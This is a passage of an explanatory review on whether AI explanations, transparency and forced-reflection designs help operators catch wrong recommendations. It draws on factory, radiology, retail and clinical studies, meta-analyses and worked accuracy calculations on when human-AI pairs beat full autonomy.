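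The abstract reports that agreement with the planner also increased with transparency, but the increase was not statistically significant. More importantly, the planner always recommended the best option under its own risk model, so the experiment did not test whether pilots would reject a wrong recommendation. The drop in checking could equally be a sensible way to save time or a danger.

The written reasons had little visible effect. Pilots checked about as often when they saw only the landing chance as when they also saw the reasons. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested that the planner should make decisions using a different method, but the method the pilot described was effectively the one it already used.

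Tatasciore and colleagues report that other studies, which put experts in realistic simulators, including ones for nuclear power plant control and ship navigation, have generally found better performance with more transparency. But they add that the experts were often supervising automation, ready to step in, rather than deciding whether to accept individual recommendations. Better performance in these simulators therefore doesn't show that operators become better at rejecting wrong advice. Changing the displays of a whole control room can also change who does what, which makes it hard to attribute better performance to the reasons shown.

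### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The clearest success with professionals comes from a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 Siemens employees with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. Every employee saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from the software. One randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas the software had flagged as possibly defective.

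In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. Again, everyone saw a score and one group also saw a heatmap. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of faulty cases that people identified as faulty and the share of sound cases that they identified as sound. Because defects are rare, a missed defect lowers this average much more than a false alarm does. The d′ and *c* values in the table below are rough estimates derived from the published averages.

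| Group | Right assessments accepted | Wrong assessments rejected | d′ | *c* | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 2.6 | −0.21 | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 4.1 | −0.17 | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 0.8 | −0.20 | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 0.9 | −0.45 | 83.8% |

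The factory results support the case for showing reasons. Workers who saw the heatmaps accepted more of the right assessments and rejected more of the wrong ones, with almost no change in bias and no loss of speed. The radiologists improved only because they accepted more of the right assessments. They rejected fewer of the wrong ones, and most of the change was a shift towards agreeing with the system. The gain in balanced accuracy was statistically significant in both experiments, but its size is uncertain. Senoner and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points for the factory and 1.1 to 8.3 for the radiologists.

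The rejection rates are based on very few images. The software missed two of the 28 defects, and its balanced accuracy of 95.6% suggests it also raised three false alarms, so it was wrong about five of the 200 boards. The same calculation for the X-rays gives five wrong assessments out of 50. The drop in the radiologists' rejection rate from 57.7% to 50.8% could easily be chance, and a different set of five errors might have produced another result. The evidence that heatmaps did not help radiologists reject wrong assessments is stronger than the evidence that heatmaps made them worse at it.

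Even in the factory, most of the extra correct decisions came from accepting correct assessments. On average, workers with a heatmap accepted about ten more of the 195 correct assessments than the score-only group did, and rejected about 0.5 more of the five wrong ones.

With heatmaps, the workers also slightly outperformed the software alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. They did so by raising fewer false alarms, on about 0.4% of the boards without defects instead of 1.7%. They found 93.0% of the defects and the software found 92.9%, so a factory that worries mainly about defective boards reaching customers would have gained almost nothing over full autonomy. The experiment had no group without the software, so it doesn't show how either arrangement compares with manual control.

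The radiologists differed from their software much more. They found 90.4% of the lesions, with or without heatmaps, while the software found only 71.4%. But they also raised false alarms on about 32% of healthy patients without heatmaps and 23% with them, compared with the software's 7%. The heatmaps made them more willing to trust the software when it classified a patient as healthy. Whether the pair did better than the software alone depends on how harmful a missed lesion is. The radiologists with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy, 83.8% to 82.2%, but the software got a larger share of all cases right, about 90% to 79%.

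The heatmaps may have worked so well in the factory because the workers could check them immediately. A worker can compare a red patch with the picture of a faultless board, whereas a radiologist has no picture of the same patient without the lesion. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience of the work. Heatmaps raised these recruits' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the workers, so expert knowledge can't account for most of the benefit.

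### Averages over many studies

Haag's meta-analysis provides a check on single experiments with large effects. It combines 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made classification decisions, such as whether a review was genuine. To isolate the effect of explanations, it compares participants who saw only the AI's answer with those who also saw an explanation, 7,706 people in total.

Haag measures effects with *Hedges' g*, the difference in average accuracy between two groups divided by the typical spread between individuals. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, this is a gain of less than one point. People with both an AI's answer and an explanation outperformed people with no support by 0.52. Comparing explained advice with no advice therefore overstates the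 benefit of the explanation, because most of the gain comes from the advice.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, the chance that weaknesses in its design or reporting distorted the result.

| Studies included | Effect of adding explanations (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 |

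Without the high-risk studies, the effect is no longer statistically significant, although its interval of −0.01 to 0.15 still includes small benefits. Haag counted excluding more than 10% of participants as a warning sign. The Siemens experiment excluded 8 of 56, or 14%, mostly because they ran out of time, but Senoner and colleagues report that the conclusion held when they reran the analysis with those people included.

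The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a 2025 review of 68 user studies of saliency maps (heatmaps), reaches a similar conclusion. The method used to produce the map had little effect on the outcome, while the AI's accuracy mattered a great deal. The maps sometimes helped, but quite often they had no effect or even made performance worse. They helped less often when people had to judge the image, as operators on an inspection line do, than when the task concerned the AI itself.

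The importance of accuracy makes sense if explanations mainly make people readier to agree. The effect on the share of correct decisions is

change in accuracy = *r* × change in right advice accepted + (1 − *r*) × change in wrong advice rejected

where *r* is again the share of advice that is right. The radiologists with heatmaps accepted 9.7 percentage points more of the right assessments and rejected 6.9 points fewer of the wrong ones. With software that is right 90% of the time, this is a gain of about eight points. If the software were right only half the time and the radiologists' behaviour changed in the same way, the gain would be 1.4 points, and below about 42% it would become a loss. An average over many studies can therefore be close to zero even if explanations changed people's behaviour in most of them.

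Reviews of automation in vehicles, aircraft and plants report greater benefits from transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a medium amount, and also made people depend more on the automation. These results probably differ from Haag's partly because the two define transparency differently. Sargent and colleagues included displays of the raw data behind the advice, which can give operators facts they would otherwise have to look up or would not have. An explanation added to an AI's answer often only restates information the person can already see.

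Medical studies also struggle to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, counts 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 of which reported positive results. But where the systems displayed explanations or uncertainty, those features had both positive and negative effects.

Most of these experiments last no more than a few hours, which may be too short for people to learn to use the reasons. In their second experiment on self-selected transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues found no difference over the first 50 missions in how well students with the full display and students with the sparse one told right advice from wrong. In the last 50, those with the full display were clearly better. Haag's average can't show how much practice matters, because the meta-analysis excluded studies in which people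 saw explanations only after a decision, to help them with the next one.

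## How explanations cause wrong acceptance and wrong overrides

An explanation can lead an operator to accept a wrong recommendation because the reasons sound convincing, or to override a right one because he thinks he has found a flaw in them. In the cooling plant, the software might recommend leaving the second chiller off because the buildings are half empty and the forecast is mild. Both reasons can be true even when a faulty sensor makes the recommendation wrong. On another day, the software might recommend starting the chiller, and the operator may reject the recommendation because he reads that the software allows half a kilowatt per person and thinks this is far too much. He may be making a mistake, because the figure also covers the kitchens and computers that run on busy days.

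### Convincing reasons for wrong advice

A program may wrongly class a beer review as positive when the review opens with praise but ends in disappointment. If the program highlights the words behind its answer, most of them will be in the opening, and a reader may stop there and miss the ending. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes this risk in an early and large test of explanations. The 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

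In the earlier studies that the researchers reviewed, the program was more accurate than the people it advised, so almost anything that made people agree with it more also made them more accurate. To remove this advantage, the researchers chose examples on which the program was about as accurate as an average person. Explanations then often raised people's accuracy when the program was right and lowered it when the program was wrong. Overall, accuracy changed very little compared with showing only the program's answer and its confidence.

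Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same pattern among 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right, but led to worse decisions where it was wrong. The gain in the first group adds about 4.6 points to overall accuracy. If all mistakes were equally serious, explanations would do harm overall only if they lowered accuracy in the other 27% of cases by more than about 17 points. A hospital might still reject the explanations if the AI was wrong mainly about its sickest patients.

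Explanations can also cancel the benefit of the recommendations they accompany. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to MIT Solve, a competition for projects that tackle social problems. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions when given without explanations. With written explanations, evaluators followed the recommendations more often and were less likely to challenge wrong ones, and their decisions did not improve.

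### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Written explanations don't always have this effect. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on LSAT questions and on visual puzzles in which a person picks the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. Each participant answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Each row of the table describes a separate group of 20 students.

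| Task and display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

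To correct wrong advice, a participant had to reject the AI's answer and find the right one, which is hard in a puzzle with eight options. The puzzle group with explanations did this 13 times out of 80, and the group with probabilities 30 times. The first version of the paper, from April, treats this as evidence that explanations substantially reduce people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. It gives a p-value below .001 for the differences in recovery, but the test statistic is the same as the one for accuracy, which suggests a copying error.

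The August revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, is more cautious. It reports a p-value of .055, just above the usual limit of .05, and describes the differences as not statistically significant. It concludes that no kind of support was consistently best. A 21-point gap between two groups of 20 people is still worth testing again with larger groups.

The same paper includes a smaller puzzle experiment in which 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. They could change their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. But the students' average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The explanations made the students more confident without improving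 their answers. An operator who feels more confident may be less inclined to recheck the answer.

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than any other group. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is partly because the questions and explanations are both text, so readers can compare them directly. By contrast, readers have to translate a verbal explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. The model's probabilities were also a poor guide on the LSAT, because it often gave wrong answers a very high probability.

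The puzzle and LSAT experiments differed in task, AI model and explanation quality, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The large benefit also needs to be replicated, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that adding explanations to a display of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

### Trust and responsibility

Operators might accept more wrong advice if an explanation makes the system look competent or makes the decision feel less like their own. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied both possibilities with 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw a chart of how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that its answers were right only half the time. On average, participants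 each changed one right answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to split the link between perceived transparency and changes to a wrong answer into separate paths. A positive number for a path means more such changes.

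| Path from perceived transparency | Link with changes to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility placed on the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who thought the AI equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer wrong changes. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible. These beliefs were associated with more wrong changes, and together they outweighed the direct benefit of finding the AI transparent.

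The paths are only correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Someone who had often followed the AI might later rate it highly to justify that choice. The researchers assigned only the charts at random, and the correlation between seeing them and making wrong changes was 0.105, small enough to have arisen by chance in a sample of 200. The study offers a plausible account of how explanations could cause overreliance, but weak evidence that they did.

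Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found a clearer effect of the display itself. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score.

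People who saw these charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, even though the charts should have exposed those scores as wrong. In one chart, English skills counted against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English. Participants did notice something was wrong, since their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by about 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by about 15. With accurate scores, the charts made little difference.

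The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but people did not report trusting it more, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the change in behaviour. This effect needs confirmation because Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis, after their planned test had failed to show that explanations make inaccurate scores more surprising.

### Unfounded corrections to a simple model

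People who can see how a system works may also correct it when they shouldn't. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment on this at a large fashion company, where allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's article from MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

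For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could follow the arithmetic of the first model but not the second.

The operators accepted more recommendations from the opaque model, especially when they felt very uncertain about demand. They also achieved better results with it, even where the two models performed about equally well. Overruling the simple model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

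DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. Allocators described trying to work out why the simple model had made a surprising recommendation. They often built a story that connected the model's inputs to its output, then overruled the recommendation because of that story. The researchers call this *overconfident troubleshooting*, which means rejecting a recommendation because one overestimates how well one understands the process behind it.

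In an invented example, a store sold 30 handbags three weeks ago, 30 the week after and 12 last week. A model that gives these weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50% recommends sending 21. The allocator sees that last week's 12 pulled the average down, remembers that it rained, and sends 30. If customers are losing interest in the handbag, she has sent too many. If the store had run out of handbags last week, sending 30 would be a good correction based on contextual knowledge. The screen shows the same arithmetic in both cases, so she can't use it to check whether her reason for overriding is a fact or a guess.

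The interviews suggested a second reason for the opaque model's success. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, and when they were unsure, they took this as a sign that the model was sound. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the colleagues' involvement combined with the allocators' inability to question the model's reasoning.

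The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of understanding, because the two models also differed in their data, their methods and what the allocators knew about who had worked on them. Some overrides of the simple model may have been sensible, since the allocators had information about holidays that the model lacked. But the lower sales suggest that the overrides did more harm than good. The experiment is weak evidence that other companies should hide their models' reasoning, because an opaque model might have fared much worse without trusted colleagues behind it.

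### The cost of checking

Whether an operator catches a bad recommendation depends partly on how much work it takes to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance even without extra measures that force people to think. They are most likely to do so when checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task, and little enough that the operator doesn't just accept the advice.

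A rough calculation shows how these costs interact. Suppose an operator needs 10 minutes to work out the right answer himself, and 60 minutes to put things right after accepting wrong advice. If he checks the reasons and finds an error, he then has to spend the 10 minutes as well. Assuming that a check reveals every error, checking takes less time on average than blind acceptance when

time to check < chance of error × (time to repair a mistake − time to do the task)

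| What the operator does | Average time if 10% of advice is wrong | Average time if 2% is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts without checking | 6 min | 1.2 min |
| Checks reasons in 2 minutes | 3 min | 2.2 min |
| Checks reasons in 7 minutes | 8 min | 7.2 min |
| Does the task himself | 10 min | 10 min |

With the less reliable system, a two-minute check saves time overall, but a seven-minute check takes longer than it saves. With the more reliable system, even a two-minute check takes longer than it saves. An operator who stops reading the reasons of a very reliable system may therefore be using his time sensibly, unless a mistake could have worse consequences than the loss of an hour.

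Finding the way out of a large maze can take several minutes, but if software draws its route, a person can follow the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The charts in the car-price experiment don't make the AI's answer this easy to check. A participant might read that a car's low mileage raised the AI's estimate, but he would still have to value the car himself to find out whether it is worth more than $15,000.

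In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations are useful only so far as they let a person verify the system's answer, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy. Their theory fits the contrast between the factory workers, who could check their heatmaps, and the radiologists, who could not.

Explanations can probably help even when people can't verify a recommendation. In the demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, nobody could check a forecast before the sales came in, but people still made better adjustments when they knew which features the algorithm had used and could tell what it was missing.

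An easy check also doesn't help if people don't make it. The job-applicant charts listed only five features, and participants had the CVs in front of them, but seeing the charts still moved their judgments towards the bad scores. They may not have compared the charts closely with the CVs, or may have assumed that the algorithm had a good reason for marking down fluent English.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

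One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before the system's advice appears. This should stop them from accepting the advice without thinking about the problem. It is one of several *cognitive forcing functions*, measures that interrupt quick decisions. Others include making people wait for the advice or letting them choose whether to see it.

Earlier studies suggested that it helps to have people decide before they see the system's advice. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had given their own assessment first. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, deciding first improved the joint performance of person and system. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced both overreliance and the trust people reported. But the last two studies compared people who decided first with people who saw the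 advice and an explanation immediately, so the benefit could have come partly from the absence of the explanation.

Spillner and colleagues separated the effect of deciding first from the effect of explanations in their experiment on students at risk of dropping out. They showed explanations to about half of the participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and about half of those who saw it immediately. Deciding first significantly increased overreliance, with or without explanations, and the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. For example, if people who saw the prediction immediately accepted half of the wrong ones, people who decided first would accept about 61%.

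The researchers suggest that participants who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's prediction. Alternatively, people whose first answer happened to match a wrong prediction may have taken the match as confirmation. The AI made only four errors and the stakes were imaginary, so the result may not apply to operators, but it shows that designers can't assume the remedy is harmless. With the remedy, the whole study also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8.

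When operators decide before seeing the AI's answer, their confidence in their own answer matters more. In the puzzle experiment with 27 students, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence 1 out of 5, but 35.9% of the time when they had rated it 5. Relying on confidence protects operators from bad advice only if they tend to be right when they feel confident. Otherwise, it leads them to reject good advice.

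Forced reflection also doesn't make a recommendation easier to verify. A compulsory pause may get an operator to trace a route through a maze, but when he has no way to check the system's reasons, it may only give him longer to find them plausible.

### Confidence and evidence on both sides

In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, showing the system's confidence worked as well as showing explanations, and confidence takes less time to read. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, how well this worked depended heavily on whether the probabilities reflected the AI's chance of being right. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probabilities across several options, so people could see that it was unsure. On the LSAT questions, it often gave a wrong answer a high probability. People who saw those probabilities accepted only 55% of the AI's right answers and were slightly less accurate than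 people who saw the answer alone.

Another remedy is to show the evidence against a recommendation as well as the evidence for it. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues gave 50 beer reviews to three groups of 50 people. One group saw the program's answer and confidence. The second also saw the words that supported the answer, and the third saw the words for and against it in different colours. People who saw evidence on both sides were less inclined to accept wrong answers than those who saw only supporting words, presumably because the display drew their attention to the negative ending of a review as well as its positive opening. Their overall accuracy was lower, but none of the differences in overall accuracy between the groups was significant.

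For the main study, the researchers added an explanation that changed with the program's confidence. It always showed the evidence for the program's answer, and it also showed the evidence for the alternative when confidence was low. This seemed to move people's agreement with the program in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy over other kinds of explanation. The approach also depends on the program's confidence being low when its answer is wrong.

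Matschak and colleagues propose, but did not test, further safeguards against overreliance, such as reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change they make because of the AI. Both would address the loss of responsibility that their statistical model links to wrong changes, but having to justify changes could also discourage people from accepting good advice.

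Unfounded overrides need a different remedy. A company could ask anyone who overrides a recommendation to name the fact that the system lacks. If the handbag allocator answered "the store ran out of stock", someone could check the stock records. "It rained" would be harder to defend without evidence that rain had kept customers away. This measure is more targeted than involving respected colleagues in development, as Tapestry did, which may make people more willing to accept a model's recommendations but doesn't help them tell which ones are wrong.

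## When operator and system together beat either alone

An operator who corrects some of the system's mistakes will usually also override some of its right answers. Whether the pair does better than either alone depends on how often he does each, and on how much better his answer or the system's is in those cases. The figures for the invented cooling plant are enough to work this out.

### The gain over full autonomy

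In ordinary conditions, which make up 90% of cases, the software is right 95% of the time and the operator 80%. In unusual conditions, the software is right 40% of the time and the operator 85%.

manual control: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 85% = 80.5%

full autonomy: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

perfect allocation: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 85% = 94%

Under perfect allocation, the system decides every ordinary case and the operator decides every unusual one. If the operator chooses whether to follow the system based only on whether a case is ordinary or unusual, advisory mode can therefore outperform full autonomy by at most 4.5 percentage points.

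A real operator will miss some unusual conditions and will sometimes suspect a shut pump when every pump is running. Say that he *takes over* a case when he decides it himself and ignores the recommendation, and that he accepts the recommendation in all other cases. Each unusual case he takes over raises the chance of a right decision by 45 points, from 40% to 85%. Each ordinary case he takes over lowers it by 15 points, from 95% to 80%. The gain over full autonomy is then

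gain = (share of unusual cases × fraction taken over × operator's advantage there) − (share of ordinary cases × fraction taken over × system's advantage there)

If he takes over 80% of the unusual cases and 10% of the ordinary ones, the gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × 45 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 15 = 3.6 − 1.35 = 2.25 points. This is half the possible improvement and makes the pair right 91.75% of the time. The pair gains even though 90 of every 170 takeovers are mistakes, because a justified takeover gains three times as much as an unjustified one loses.

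The gain from combining operator and system disappears when the operator takes over about 27% of the ordinary cases. That limit is much lower if the system is better in unusual conditions.

| System right in unusual cases | Full autonomy | Pair (80% and 10% taken over) | Gain | Ordinary takeovers at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89.5% | 91.75% | +2.25 | 27% |
| 60% | 91.5% | 92.15% | +0.65 | 15% |
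| 80% | 93.5% | 92.55% | −0.95 | 3% |

The pair's accuracy rises from row to row, so a manager comparing each season with the last will see steady progress. But in the last row, the plant would do better without the operator's decisions, even though he still judges unusual cases better than the system does.

The formula counts all mistakes equally. If a mistake in unusual conditions does three times as much damage, the limit in the first row rises from 27% to 80%.

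The formula also assumes that accuracy within a condition doesn't depend on which cases the operator takes over. He may do less harm than it predicts if he takes over the ordinary cases he is surest about. He may do more if he steps in whenever a recommendation looks odd, since it may look odd only because the software has used a reading he hasn't noticed.

For the same reason, the override rate from the plant's log is the wrong number for the formula. When the operator takes over a case, he often reaches the software's answer anyway. If the questions are yes-or-no and the operator's errors are unrelated to the software's, the two disagree in only 23% of ordinary cases, and the software is right in most of those. If he overrode the software in 10% of ordinary cases, all of them disagreements, the pair would lose almost six points instead of 1.35 and do worse than full autonomy.

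### When the two correct each other's errors

Disagreements give a more direct test. Under the same assumptions, the operator's 170 takeovers in the first row change the decision in about 66 cases, about 44 correctly and 22 wrongly. The difference, 22.5 before rounding, equals the gain of 2.25 points on 1,000 cases.

Campagner and colleagues prove that this kind of count settles the matter in general. Their main theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which the operator never departs from an answer that he and the system share. The pair is then more accurate than either alone if, and only if, both of these hold:

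correct overrides > wrong overrides

correct acceptances > wrong acceptances

An acceptance here means that the operator gives up his own answer for the system's.

The pair's decisions differ from the system's only where the operator overrides it. Each correct override adds one right decision and each wrong one removes one, so the pair beats the system when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. Similarly, the pair's decisions differ from the operator's own only where he accepts advice against his first judgement, so the pair beats the operator when more of those changes are right than wrong. If the system alone is more accurate than the operator alone, a pair that beats the system also beats the operator.

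This is much harder to meet than the broken-leg condition, which only requires the operator to catch at least one mistake. Here he has to catch real mistakes more often than he judges correct recommendations to be wrong.

Operators sometimes abandon an answer that the system has just confirmed, and a more general version of the theorem allows for this. For the operator and system together to beat either alone, the surplus of correct over wrong overrides and the surplus of correct over wrong acceptances must each exceed the net loss from these changes of mind. The net loss is the number of right shared answers the operator abandoned minus the number of wrong shared answers the operator corrected.

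### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions on seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 12 radiologists judged knee injuries on MRI scans. Alone, they were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%, while the final decisions were right 77% of the time. The radiologists correctly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so the first condition failed. They correctly accepted its answer 46 times and wrongly 21 times, so the second condition held and they did slightly better than they had alone.

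| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
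| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone only in the last three studies. In each of those, the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate, and wrong overrides outnumbered correct ones.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a *dominance trap*. A strong AI can prevent complementarity if clinicians fail to pick out the cases it gets wrong. Across the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians rejected the AI's right answer and kept their own wrong one 1,339 times. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times, and they corrected the AI 1,019 times. Campagner and colleagues suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it, but these counts suggest that rejecting good advice was the larger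 problem.

The problem in these studies seems to be that clinicians go on overriding a better AI even though it leaves them fewer good opportunities to do so. The radiologists kept their own answer in 91% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, but also in 84% of those where it was right. The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions kept theirs in 64% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong and in 23% of those where it was right. Greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the endoscopists' success, since they were also far better at choosing when to defer to the AI.

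Some of the apparent benefit may have nothing to do with the AI. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians' final decisions included 70 more correct answers than their first ones. Of these, 37 came from cases in which the clinician's first answer matched the AI's and the clinician then changed it. Those corrections can't have come from the AI's answer, but they might have come from a second look at the video. The three successes also vary as evidence. The X-ray study contains only 288 decisions, and only the X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI, while the other five used simulated ones.

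### Why autonomy may eventually win

In the model by Amin and colleagues, the operator counts twice any evidence that he and the system share. The best arrangement therefore depends on how good the system is and on the overlap, the fraction of the system's evidence that the operator already has. This is a reason to expect the best arrangement to change as systems improve.

| Overlap | Weak system | Better system | Very good system |
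|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | advisory mode | advisory mode | full autonomy |
| From 50% to an upper limit | manual control | advisory mode | full autonomy |
| Above the limit | manual control | full autonomy | full autonomy |

With low overlap, even a weak system helps because it mostly adds new information. With more overlap, a weak system does harm. At 60% overlap, for example, a system helps only if its evidence is at least a fifth as informative as everything the operator already knows. When overlap exceeds the upper limit, advisory mode is never the best choice, and full autonomy is best as soon as the system is more accurate than the operator.

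The limit is 75% if half of the operator's knowledge comes from evidence about the case and half from general expectations, such as how warm the building usually is. It approaches 100% if nearly all of his knowledge comes from that evidence.

The earlier thermometer example shows why the system eventually does best on its own. The operator again averages four thermometers, and a quarter of the thermometers that the system averages are among those four. The table shows the average squared error of each estimate.

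| Thermometers the system averages | Of these, also read by the operator | Operator alone | System alone | Operator with advice | Ideal use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.156 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.077 |

In the first two rows, the operator with advice has a smaller error than the operator or the system alone. In the last row, he still has one thermometer that the system lacks, and an ideal reasoner could use it to reduce the error from 0.083 to 0.077. But he also counts three thermometers twice, which adds more error than his extra thermometer removes, so the plant gets a better estimate from the system alone.

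Amin and colleagues conclude that autonomy is unavoidable if systems keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. In their model, autonomy never beats advisory mode when operators use advice ideally. Training operators, or giving them a display that separates new information from what they already have, would therefore keep advisory mode worthwhile for longer. Amin and colleagues also recommend training systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

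This conclusion depends on the operator always blending his estimate with the system's in the same way. The cooling plant's operator can instead recognise when he knows something decisive. If the software's accuracy in ordinary cases rose from 95% to 99%, his gain over full autonomy would fall only from 2.25 to 1.89 points. That gain would disappear if a new sensor let the software handle shut pumps.

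### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of the question, found that people and AI together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are again in Hedges' *g*.

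| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The pairs did clearly better than people alone. But on the measures the researchers chose, the pairs did worse on average than either the person or the system alone, whichever was more accurate.

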